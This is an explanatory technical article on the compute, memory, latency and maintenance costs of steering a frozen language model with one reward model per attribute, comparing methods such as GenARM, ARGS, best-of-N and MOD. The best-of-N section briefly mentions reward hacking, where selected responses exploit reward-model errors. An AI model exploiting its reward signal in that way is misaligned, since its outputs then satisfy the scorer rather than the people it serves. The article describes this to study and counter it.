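# The cost of running a separate reward model for each attribute in inference-time alignment

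## How separate reward models steer a frozen language model

Inference-time alignment methods steer a large language model while it generates text, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). This frozen model is called the base model. A second model, the reward model, scores partial or complete text, and the system uses the scores to choose which text to keep. Some papers call this approach test-time alignment or decoding-time alignment.

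People may want a chatbot's answer to be helpful, harmless and perhaps funny. Each quality that a system scores is an attribute, and attributes can conflict. For example, the most helpful reply to someone who wants to fake a tweet from the president is also a harmful one. The most direct design for K attributes uses K reward models, one per attribute, and a weight for each. Every added attribute therefore means another model to run, store and maintain. The size of this burden depends on what a reward model computes and how often the system calls it.

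### From comparisons to a score

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass runs the text through the network's layers once. In a language model, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. A reward model is usually the same kind of network with a different output layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes building one from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with a linear layer that turns the internal state at the last token into a single number, the score. This small output layer is the head, and the large transformer beneath it is the backbone. Backbones range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, so they account for nearly all of the computation needed to produce a score.

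The training data consist of pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt $x$ and marks one as better ($y_w$) and the other as worse ($y_l$). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, then links these choices to the reward scores $r$:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) implements the loss in one line of code and says that most of the work is in the data pipeline around it.

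The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. A score of 3 from one reward model is therefore not comparable to a score of 3 from another. When scores from several models are added together, a constant shift in one model's scores does not affect the ranking, because it raises all candidates equally. Differences in spread do affect it. A model whose scores range over twenty points will dominate the total over one whose scores range over two, unless the weights correct for it.

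The labels are also imperfect because reasonable annotators disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A single overall label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "scalar collapse" and lists it among the limits of the standard reward model. All dimensions of quality are combined into one number, and the balance between, say, safety and helpfulness is fixed before anyone uses the model. Separate labels avoid this. The PKU-SafeRLHF-10K dataset, which several of the experiments below use, records one preference for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

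### Why leave the base model frozen

The usual way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model. This training builds in one balance of attributes, so changing the balance requires another training run. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that developers may have to retrain for each application, user population or change in safety requirements.

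The RLHF objective has a known exact solution, however:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$$

The target distribution is the base model's probability for each response $y$, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Both factors are available without training the base model. But the rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write, which is too large to compute. Inference-time methods approximate the target distribution in different ways without computing $Z(x)$.

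Steering a frozen model with a separate reward model becomes more appealing as the base model grows, because the reward model can be much smaller. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to steer a frozen model with 70 billion. This closed more than 70% of the gap in win rate between the frozen model and a version fine-tuned on preference data, without any training at the 70-billion scale. With GPT-4 as the opponent, the share fell to a little over 60% on the length-controlled win rate and 50% on the raw one.

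### Scoring whole responses, segments or tokens

Best-of-N is the simplest procedure. The base model writes N complete responses, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With K reward models, the system must compute K × N scores. The method suits ordinary reward models because they were trained on finished text. In experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, it gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods they compared. However, the base model must write N responses to deliver one, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes the delay and memory use as prohibitive when N is large. Best-of-N is also open to reward hacking, the selection of responses that exploit errors in the reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that this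 problem remains even when performance is measured by win rate, and proposes a variant that provably removes it.

Segment-level methods intervene before the response is complete. The base model drafts several versions of the next segment, perhaps a sentence. The reward model scores them, and generation continues from one that scores well. A weak opening can then be discarded after one segment instead of after a whole response. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) places these methods between whole-response and token-level guidance.

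Token-level methods adjust the choice of every token, so a response of L tokens involves L rounds of scoring. ARGS, an early token-level method, takes the base model's most likely next tokens (ten in Xu and colleagues' runs), appends each one separately to the text so far, and scores the results with an ordinary reward model. It then multiplies each reward by a weight $w$ and adds it to the base model's log-probability for that token. In principle, a transformer can process only the new tokens at each step by keeping a key-value cache, which stores what its attention layers computed for earlier tokens. But each model needs its own cache because the contents depend on that model's weights.

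Segment-level and token-level methods need scores for unfinished text, whereas best-of-N scores only complete responses. Standard training constrains only the score after the final token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured the effect on seven backbones from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Standard reward models picked the better of two responses 84 to 94% of the time at the end of the response, but only 48 to 60% of the time halfway through, which is about chance for most of them. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the first half of a response does not determine the quality of the whole. But most of it can be avoided in at least the larger models, since adding two terms to the training loss raised halfway accuracy to 88.9% on the largest backbone without reducing final accuracy. The same change reached only 57.6% on the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone.

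The effect also appears in generated text. Xu and colleagues found that ARGS produced gibberish on longer answers at its default reward weight of 1.5, and had to lower it to 0.4. One solution is to complete the response from each candidate token before scoring it, but this requires generating many extra tokens for every token of output.

### Reward models built to score the next token

GenARM's answer is a different kind of reward model. An autoregressive reward model (ARM) keeps the language model's output layer and defines the reward of a response as a sum over its tokens:

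$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $\pi_r$ is a probability distribution over next tokens, as in a language model. Training uses the same preference pairs and nearly the same loss as before. It pushes the summed log-probability of the better response above that of the worse one. In a harmlessness ARM that Xu and colleagues inspected, words such as "respect" and "kind" received high token scores, while "ignore" and "cruel" received low ones, although annotators had not labelled individual words.

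An autoregressive reward model (ARM) needs fewer calls than an ordinary reward model, which scores one candidate continuation at a time. The ARM scores every token in the vocabulary in one forward pass, so each step of generation takes one pass through the base model and one through the ARM.

Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to log-probabilities does not limit what they can express. Any reward function can be turned into a log-probability by subtracting a quantity that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the ideal steered distribution. The proof concerns whole responses, but in use the system rescales probabilities at each token and never computes $Z(x)$. This is not equivalent to steering whole responses, because an exact next-token probability would have to account for every possible continuation. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call token-level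 guidance a heuristic, and the description also fits GenARM.

### Combining several attributes

For K attributes the standard recipe is a weighted sum. A user or operator supplies a preference vector $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K)$ of non-negative weights that sum to one, and the total reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

In best-of-N this total ranks the candidates. GenARM trains one ARM per attribute and applies the sum at every token:

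$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \log \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, the response so far is "You should", and the next token can only be "spray", "call" (a professional) or "burn". There are two ARMs, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and $\beta = 1$. The first preference vector gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness a weight of 0.2, and the second swaps these weights.

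| Next token | Base model | Helpfulness ARM | Harmlessness ARM | Result with (0.8, 0.2) | Result with (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spray | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| call | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| burn | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

For "spray" under the first vector, the sum is ln 0.50 + 0.8 × ln 0.60 + 0.2 × ln 0.15 = −0.69 − 0.41 − 0.38 = −1.48. The same calculation gives −3.09 for "call" and −3.17 for "burn". Exponentiating the three sums and dividing each result by the total of the three results gives the fifth column. The fifth and sixth columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. Under the second vector, "call" overtakes "spray" because the weights change, while the three models' outputs stay the same. After choosing a token, the system appends it to the text and runs all three models again.

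In practice, the weights need more care than the formula suggests. To trace the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, Xu and colleagues varied the helpfulness coefficient from 0 to 1 and the harmlessness coefficient from 5 to 0. These ranges were found for two particular models, and setting both coefficients to 0.5 may not balance the two attributes equally.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, argue that the weighted sum ignores conflicts between attributes. They replace it with a game in which each attribute's reward model sets how much of its allotted influence to use at each step. Chittepu and colleagues keep a sum but use a small calibration set to derive the weight on harm from a stated limit on expected harm. Neither proposal reduces the number of models, because the game still needs one ARM per attribute and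 the calibrated sum still needs a reward model and a separate model of harm.

### Why builders chose separate models, and how MOD differs

Separate reward models are useful mainly because they are independent. Developers can train each one on its own dataset, so they don't need to collect humour labels for the prompts that have harmlessness labels. An operator can change the weight given to each reward between requests. If the harmlessness model is faulty, a developer can retrain it without changing the others.

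ARMs are also trained independently of any base model, so the same ARM can later steer several. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a language model on preference pairs, instead needs a specified reference model during training, which ties the result to that model. An ARM and the base models it steers must still share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because the rule adds their log-probabilities for the same token.

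Using separate autoregressive reward models (ARMs) adds computation and can also reduce output quality. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that ARMs trained independently can give conflicting guidance when a system combines them. *PARM* and *UniARM* (2026) both replace the separate ARMs with a single model that takes the preference vector as input.

GenARM is easy to confuse with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, introduced a few months earlier. MOD also combines next-token probabilities with a preference vector. What it combines, however, are K complete language models, each fine-tuned for one attribute, and it uses no reward model during generation. In its main form it picks the token with the largest value of

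$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \log \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

There is no separate term for the base model because every fine-tuned model already contains it. If each fine-tuned model solved its own RLHF problem exactly, it would equal the base model times $e^{r_i/\beta}$, rescaled. Since the weights sum to one, the weighted product of these models would be the base model times $e^{\sum_i \alpha_i r_i/\beta}$, again rescaled, which is also GenARM's target distribution.

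MOD and GenARM differ in what a builder has to train and run. For three attributes and a base model of 65 billion parameters, MOD requires three fine-tuned models of that size. GenARM requires the frozen base model and three reward models, which may have 7 billion parameters each. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that loading several models takes extra memory, and they reduce the amount with LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix, so a large model can be specialized by adding few new parameters. MOD also has a weak-to-strong variant, in which K small fine-tuned models guide one large frozen model. In practice, this variant differs little from GenARM.

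### Measuring a trade-off

When attributes conflict, researchers can't determine which method is better from a single score. Instead, they run a method under many preference vectors and plot the attribute scores it achieves. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The results that no other result dominates form the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs.

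Hypervolume (HV) is the size of the region of attribute scores between the front and a fixed, poor reference point. A larger HV means better or more varied trade-offs, but HV does not measure whether users get the particular trade-off they ask for. Mean inner product (MIP) addresses this by multiplying each attribute's weight in a preference vector by the reward achieved for that attribute under that vector, adding up the products, and averaging the sums over all the vectors tested.

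HV and MIP can rank methods differently. Lin and colleagues compared GenARM and MOD on helpfulness and harmlessness, using Alpaca-7B as the base model and eleven preference vectors. GenARM had a higher HV (99.34 against 89.96), meaning its trade-offs were better as a set, but a much lower MIP (0.80 against 2.15), meaning they followed the requested weights less closely. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the separate training of the ARMs. Unequal spreads between the two ARMs' scores could produce the same pattern, and the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

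Both metrics also depend on the scoring models. Reward scores have no natural zero, and adding a constant to all of them raises every method's MIP by that constant, so a percentage improvement in MIP means very little. Differences between methods under the same scorers are informative. The number of attributes tested is also informative. GenARM's own experiments used two, and those of Lin and colleagues used at most three.

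## How computation, memory and delay grow with each added attribute

Someone building a system with ten attributes has to estimate its computation, memory and delay from experiments with two or three. These grow at different rates, so each needs its own estimate.

### Counting operations

Almost every weight in a transformer takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token the model processes. A forward pass therefore costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. For a base model with $P$ parameters and $K$ ARMs with $p$ parameters each, every generated token costs about

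$$C_{\text{token}} = 2(P + Kp)$$

operations. The marginal cost of an attribute is $2p$, whether it is the second attribute or the tenth. How much this matters depends on the size of the base model, because steering multiplies the cost of running the base model alone by $1 + Kp/P$.

If the base model has 70 billion parameters and each reward model has 8 billion, the base model performs 140 billion operations per token and each reward model adds 16 billion, or 11%. With three attributes, the total is 188 billion. With nine, the reward models together have 72 billion parameters, more than the base model, and steering more than doubles the computation.

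The same $p$ works for both ordinary reward models and ARMs. Xu and colleagues built one of each from the same 7-billion-parameter model and counted 6.61 billion parameters in the ordinary one and 6.74 billion in the ARM, a difference of 2%.

The estimate leaves out attention's comparison of each new token with all earlier ones, because that work depends on the length of the text. For models with the dimensions of Llama 3 (Meta's open-weight family), the comparison adds about 3% to the computation of the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% to that of the 70-billion-parameter model at 1,000 tokens. At 8,192 tokens it adds 27% and 15%, so long conversations increase the computation of a small reward model proportionally more than that of a large base model.

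Other procedures send more tokens through the models. In best-of-N, the base model writes N responses of L tokens, which takes $2PNL$ operations. Each reward model then reads all of them, which takes $2pNL$. The total is

$$C_{\text{best-of-}N} = 2NL(P + Kp)$$

Each attribute still adds $p/P$ of the base model's computation, but the absolute amount is N times larger. With N = 16, one more 8-billion-parameter reward model adds 256 billion operations per delivered token, more than the base model uses to write one token. The same formula applies to segment-level methods if every model keeps its cache, with N replaced by the number of drafts per segment. ARGS writes only one response, but each reward model scores $c$ candidates for every token kept.

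| Procedure | Operations per delivered token | 70B base, three 8B reward models (billions) | Marginal cost of one attribute (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 2(P + Kp) | 188 | 16 |
| ARGS, 10 candidates | 2(P + 10Kp) | 620 | 160 |
| Segment-level, 5 drafts | 2 × 5(P + Kp) | 940 | 80 |
| Best-of-16 | 2 × 16(P + Kp) | 3,008 | 256 |

These figures cover only the response. Each model must also process the prompt separately, so a prompt of M tokens adds $2M(P + Kp)$ operations. When a 4,000-token document precedes a 200-token answer, GenARM uses about 95% of its operations to process the document.

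### Memory for weights and caches

At 16-bit precision, a parameter takes 2 bytes, so the weights occupy $2(P + Kp)$ bytes. In the example, that is 140 GB for the base model and 16 GB for each reward model.

Token-level guidance also needs a key-value cache for every model. For each token of text, each layer stores a key and a value, so the cache grows by

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times 2 \text{ bytes}$$

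per token. The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes per stored number. Llama 3's 70-billion version has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, which gives 0.33 MB per token. The 8-billion version has 32 layers with the same heads, which gives 0.13 MB. The smaller model has 11% of the parameters but 40% of the cache, and three such reward models need more cache than the base model does.

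For one conversation of 8,192 tokens, the caches take up 2.7 GB for the base model and 1.1 GB for each reward model, which is small compared with the weights. But a server usually handles many conversations at once, and although these can share one copy of the weights, each needs its own caches. The following table shows the memory needed for 32 simultaneous conversations of this length.

| Attributes (K) | Operations per token, relative to the base model alone | Weights (GB) | Caches (GB) | Total (GB) |
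|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 140 | 86 | 226 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 156 | 120 | 276 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 188 | 189 | 377 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 220 | 258 | 478 |
| 9 | 2.03 | 284 | 395 | 679 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 300 | 429 | 729 |

Each attribute adds about 50 GB of memory. On this server, the reward models take up more memory than the base model once K reaches 5, well before they overtake it in parameters. The unsteered model needs at least three 80 GB accelerators (the processors that run such models), and the model with ten attributes needs at least ten.

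A system could save memory by discarding the caches and reprocessing the whole text at every step, but this slows generation. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) measured the effect on 50 mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a reward model that chose among five candidates per step. Keeping the cache between steps made generation more than four times faster.

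Best-of-N avoids some of this memory use because its reward models read finished responses in a single pass and don't need caches that persist from token to token. The system can also load the reward models one at a time, which keeps peak memory almost independent of K. But loading 16 GB of weights for each attribute takes time, so this approach suits overnight processing better than live chat.

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to memory use. Lin and colleagues list 4.59 million learnable parameters for three ARMs and 1.53 million for their single unified model, and describe the unified design as roughly K times more parameter-efficient. This threefold difference counts only the LoRA adapters. Each separately loaded ARM in that experiment also has a backbone of 1.1 billion parameters, which takes about 2.2 GB.

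### Why operation counts do not predict delay

To generate one token of one response, an accelerator has to read all of a model's weights from memory, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. At 400 trillion operations per second, well under half the chip's peak, the 16 billion operations for one token take 0.04 milliseconds. A pass over ten tokens therefore takes hardly longer than a pass over one, provided all ten are available at the start.

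Timings by Xu and colleagues fit this account. They generated 128 tokens on an Nvidia A6000 with a base model and a reward model, each with 7 billion parameters. By the formulas above, ARGS with ten candidates should need 5.5 times as many operations as GenARM. It took only 6% longer (7.74 seconds against 7.28), probably because the reward model can process the ten candidates together. Transfer-Q took 130.53 seconds. Before scoring, it extends each of ten candidates by 20 tokens, which the base model has to generate in sequence because each token depends on the ones before it.

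By the same reasoning, an added reward model requires more computation in best-of-N than in GenARM but adds less delay. Suppose the base model has written 16 responses of 500 tokens. An added 8-billion-parameter reward model must process 8,000 tokens, which requires 128 trillion operations and takes about 0.3 seconds at the rate above. In GenARM, an added ARM of the same size performs one-sixteenth as many operations, but it needs 500 passes, one after each new token, and reading the weights 500 times takes 2.4 seconds.

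For token-level guidance, the delay therefore depends mainly on how many passes the system makes in a row. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) provides a direct check. It introduced a method and software library for generating text from weighted combinations of several models' next-token probabilities. Its timing experiment used one model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, under different prompts, so every call took about the same time.

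| Model calls per token | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 48.4–49.3 |
| 4 | 97.0 |

Each added call took about 24 milliseconds, almost as long as the first, so the delay grew linearly up to four calls. The method's speculative mode drafts several tokens with some of the prompted versions before checking them with the others. This reduced the delay in the four-call cases to 43–46 milliseconds.

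Combining the scores adds little delay beyond the passes that produce them. The method in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) recalculates the attribute weights for each block of text to protect whichever attributes are doing worst. Its generation was less than 4.5% slower than that of other controlled-decoding methods, which steer blocks of text without that calculation.

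Delay barely rises when an added attribute doesn't require another model pass. *Persona-judge* (2025) describes preferences in the prompt and uses language models, rather than separate reward models, to judge the proposed tokens. Generation took 8.82 seconds with one preference, 8.91 with two and 9.13 with three. These differences are smaller than the reported variation between measurements, about 0.4 seconds either way.

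### Fitting a line to the published timings

Lin and colleagues and *UniARM* both timed GenARM with three ARMs against a unified reward model, which takes the preference vector as input and needs only one pass per token. Neither comparison includes the base model running alone. Two assumptions make it possible to estimate that time anyway: the models run one after another, and the unified model takes as long as one ARM. The total time is then

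$$T = b + Ka$$

where $b$ is the time for the base model and any fixed overhead, and $a$ is the time for one ARM. GenARM with three attributes takes $b + 3a$, and the unified model takes $b + a$. The difference between the two timings is $2a$. In Lin and colleagues' experiment it is 48.39 − 38.96 = 9.43 seconds, so $a$ is about 4.7 seconds and $b$ about 34.2.

| | Lin and colleagues | *UniARM* |
|---|---|---|
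| Base model | 7B | 13B |
| Each reward model | 1.1B | 7B |
| Output and hardware | 512 tokens, Nvidia A40 | 128 tokens, Nvidia A800 |
| GenARM, K = 3 | 48.39 s | 18.61 s |
| Unified model, K = 3 | 38.96 s | 8.69 s |
| Measured speed-up | 1.24 | 2.14 |
| Speed-up predicted from parameter counts | 1.27 | 1.70 |
| Fitted marginal cost, a | 4.7 s | 5.0 s |
| Fitted fixed cost, b | 34.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Extrapolation: GenARM at K = 10 | 81 s | 53 s |
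| Extrapolation: speed-up at K = 10 | 2.1 | 6.1 |

Both assumptions are reasonable starting points. *UniARM* used the language-model-arithmetic library for decoding, whose own timings rise as they would if the calls ran in sequence. *UniARM* also timed two unified models, its own and PARM, and both took 8.69 seconds although they process the preference vector differently.

Lin and colleagues write that using one reward model instead of K contributes to "$k\times$ faster inference". With K = 3, the measured speed-ups are 1.24 and 2.14. A K-fold reduction is a fair description of the reward models' share of the work, but the base model still has to run. Under the linear model the overall speed-up is

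$$\frac{b + Ka}{b + a}$$

which is always below K and comes close to it only when a reward model is much slower than the base model. Builders usually choose the opposite arrangement, a small reward model steering a large base model. For the 70-billion and 8-billion pair, parameter counts predict a speed-up of 1.21 at K = 3 and 1.92 at K = 10.

The first fit agrees well with model size: the time each ARM adds ($a$) is 14% of the fixed time ($b$), and the ARM has 16% as many parameters as the base model. In the second fit, $a$ is a third larger than $b$, although an ARM with 7 billion parameters should take about half as long as a base model with 13 billion.

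The chip itself is unlikely to explain the fitted marginal delay of 39 milliseconds per token, because an A800 can read the 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model in about 7 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues' GenARM run took 57 milliseconds per token for two 7-billion-parameter models, or about 28 milliseconds per model, on a card with much slower memory.

One possible explanation is that an ARM in GenARM took longer per pass than the unified model did. *UniARM* describes how to fold its adapter into the model's weights before generation, which removes the adapter's extra calculations. Software that keeps GenARM's LoRA adapters separate must do extra small multiplications in every layer. If the base model and the unified model share the 8.69 seconds in proportion to their sizes, the base model takes 5.6 seconds, the unified model 3.0, and each of GenARM's three ARMs 4.3. GenARM would then take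 49 seconds at K = 10 instead of 53, so the extrapolation is less sensitive to the assumption than the estimates of $a$ and $b$ are.

Memory may also have contributed. If the system loaded the base model and the three ARMs as separate 16-bit copies, their weights would take 68 GB of the A800's 80 GB, and a fourth ARM would not fit. The extrapolation to K = 10 would therefore describe a system with more memory than the one in the experiment. Lin and colleagues' models are smaller, and their weights for ten attributes would take 36 GB of an A40's 48 GB.

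The first fit agrees with model size, but differences in implementation could have affected it. In the same experiment, the weak-to-strong variant of MOD took 58.98 seconds, 10.6 more than GenARM, although both use the same number and sizes of models. That difference is larger than the 9.4 seconds between GenARM and the unified model, so implementation can affect the timing as much as two extra reward models. Each fit also uses two timings to determine two unknowns, which leaves no data to test whether the relationship is linear. A builder could test this before training ten reward models by loading copies of one and timing K = 1, 2, 5 and 10 with the same software.

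### What parallel hardware changes

The base model and the reward models all need the same input at each step, the text so far. They don't need one another's results until the system adds up the log-probabilities. If every model has its own accelerator, the total time falls from $b + Ka$ to roughly

$$\max(b, a) + \text{time to exchange results}$$

Under the fit to Lin and colleagues' timings, generation at K = 10 would take about 34 seconds plus the exchange, instead of 81. The base model is the slowest part, so the ARMs add no delay beyond the exchange. They don't each need their own accelerator. A second A40 could run seven of these ARMs in turn while the first runs the base model, because 7 × 4.7 = 33 seconds, but an eighth would start to delay the base model.

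An autoregressive reward model (ARM) sends little data at each step, about 256 KB with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. But it must send this for every token, and the next step cannot start until the slowest model has finished. In best-of-N, each reward model sends only one score per response, after the response is complete.

*MATO* (2026) compared sequential and parallel processing. It runs the language model with a different prompt for each attribute and adjusts the balance between the attributes during generation. When these runs happened one after another, the delay rose roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, from 0.16 to 0.56 seconds per token. When they were batched or run in parallel, the delay stayed between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds per token over the tested range.

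MATO's result is a favourable case for batching because all its branches use the same weights, which an accelerator can read once and apply to the whole batch. Separate reward models have different weights, so the accelerator has to read each set. Models running at the same time on one chip share its memory bandwidth, so a comparable reduction in delay requires more chips.

Parallel hardware does not reduce the total work. For the 70-billion-parameter example with ten attributes, the models still perform 300 billion operations per token, and the weights and caches still take 729 GB. Hardware costs can rise because some of the chips are idle part of the time. Giving each model in Lin and colleagues' setting its own A40 would occupy eleven accelerators for 34 seconds at K = 10, or 377 accelerator-seconds, whereas running the models in sequence on one A40 takes 81 accelerator-seconds. In the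 parallel arrangement, an accelerator with one ARM would be busy only 14% of the time.

A busy service can fill the idle time with other users' requests. Separate ARMs suit this well because the system uses the preference vector only when it combines the outputs, so users with different vectors can share a batch. In a large batch, each read of the weights serves many requests, and arithmetic eventually limits speed instead of memory reads. The operation count then predicts throughput well, meaning the total tokens the service produces per second. This applies even to a modular framework such as *Swiss-Knife* (2026), in which an operator can replace each component independently, if every attribute has its own full-sized model. When arithmetic is the limit, a service that adds ten 8-billion-parameter reward models to a 70-billion-parameter base model can produce only about 47% as many tokens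 per second as the base model alone on the same hardware.

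## What has to be maintained for each reward model

Separate reward models also create work between requests. Developers have to label data for each model, train it, calibrate it (adjust the scales and weights that combine its scores with the others) and test the models together. Four events cause most of this work.

| Event | New labels | Training | Calibration | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute is added | Preference pairs for that attribute | One new reward model | Scale of the new scores, and their balance with the rest | Every weighting that includes the attribute |
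| A reward model is retrained | Only if the old labels were at fault | One reward model | Scale of its scores | Every weighting that includes the attribute |
| The base model is replaced | A sample of the new model's responses | None if the reward models still rank well; all K ARMs if the vocabulary changes | All scales and weights | Everything |
| The preference weights change | None | None | None | The new weighting, if untested |

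### Adding an attribute

A new attribute needs response pairs labelled for which response is better on it. Developers can sometimes reuse existing responses. Chen and colleagues trained a helpfulness ARM and a harmlessness ARM on the same response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, using a different label for each. A humour ARM would need a third label, and probably other responses too, because answers to prompts that probe for harmful behaviour are rarely funny.

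Labelling is likely to take longer than training. Chen and colleagues report that training each ARM on 8,000 examples took 1.6 hours on one Nvidia A100. At one minute per judgement, labelling 8,000 new pairs would take 133 hours.

Each attribute also needs a second scorer for evaluation. If the same reward model both steers and grades the output, the grade will include any errors that the steering exploited. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends independent tests for this reason.

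Adding an attribute may also require a new search for the best decoding settings. *Swiss-Knife* ran a separate search for each of three attributes and found very different settings. The best number of candidates per step was 7 for helpfulness, 11 for harmlessness and 3 for honesty. The best selection temperature, which controls how random the final choice is, ranged from 1.69 to 21.03. The combined system used rounded averages of these values. A fourth attribute would change the averages, which would change the output even for users who give the new attribute no weight.

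### Retraining a model can change its influence

A retrained reward model can rank responses more accurately and still upset the balance between attributes. Suppose that retraining on cleaner labels doubles the typical reward gap between a more harmful and a less harmful response from 1 to 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that annotators prefer the less harmful one rises from 73% to 88%. But harmlessness now also counts twice as much in the weighted sum, even though the preference vector hasn't changed.

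To see why, write the score that reward model $i$ gives to candidate $c$ as

$$r_i(c) = m_i + s_i z_i(c)$$

where $m_i$ is the average score over the candidates, $s_i$ is their standard deviation (the spread) and $z_i(c)$ is the standardised score. The weighted sum then becomes

$$\sum_i \alpha_i r_i(c) = \sum_i (\alpha_i s_i)\, z_i(c) + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so without normalisation a model's influence is its weight times the spread of its scores. Using the standardised scores $z_i$ in the weighted sum instead gives each model a coefficient of $\alpha_i$, however its raw scores are scaled or shifted.

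*Swiss-Knife* tested what happens without this step. A small language model drafts seven versions of the next part of an answer, and three reward models score them. The system then runs a tournament between the drafts, which also accounts for fluency, and selects one using the tournament result and the reward scores. The test used 60 prompts and seven preference vectors, with a larger language model as the judge.

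The spreads of the harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty scores were in the ratio 6.4 : 4.5 : 1.0. With equal weights, the models' predicted shares of influence were therefore 52.2%, 39.0% and 8.9%, which left the honesty model with less than a tenth of the influence instead of a third.

| Judged score | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced score (harmonic mean of the three below) | 0.741 | 0.524 |
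| Quality | 0.792 | 0.596 |
| Honesty | 0.660 | 0.414 |
| Safety | 0.963 | 0.971 |

Honesty fell most, quality fell less and safety did not change significantly, the order the influence shares predict. *Swiss-Knife* treats this as confirmation of the mechanism, but its results for individual preference vectors suggest that something else caused most of the decline. Three of the seven vectors give all the weight to a single reward model, so unequal spreads between reward models can't matter there. The balanced score still fell by an average of 0.20 at those three vectors, compared with 0.22 at the four mixed ones. (These averages compare the 60-prompt run without normalisation with the main 120-prompt run.) Honesty was only 0.396 even when the honesty model had all the weight.

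A likelier cause is that the test removed all normalisation, including the step that puts the reward scores and the tournament result on a common scale. Without that step, the tournament term was typically about 524 times as large as the reward term, so the reward scores hardly affected the final selection. The drop from 0.741 to 0.524 therefore shows that this system depends on normalisation, but it is weak evidence about mismatched reward models. The algebra above is a better argument on that point.

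Normalisation did not give users much control either. The correlation between the weight requested for an attribute and the score achieved on it was −0.01 without normalisation and 0.21 with it, and 0.21 is not significantly different from zero with so few preference vectors.

Standardising scores within each batch of candidates can magnify meaningless differences. If all seven drafts are almost equally harmless, dividing by their tiny spread makes the differences between them count as much as real ones. Developers can instead measure each model's spread once on a fixed set of responses, but they must repeat the measurement after every retraining. GenARM has no automatic normalisation, and the coefficient ranges that Xu and colleagues chose for their two ARMs would also need revising after retraining. The survey recommends documenting and versioning normalisation and aggregation rules together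 with the reward model, so that restoring an old model also restores its scale.

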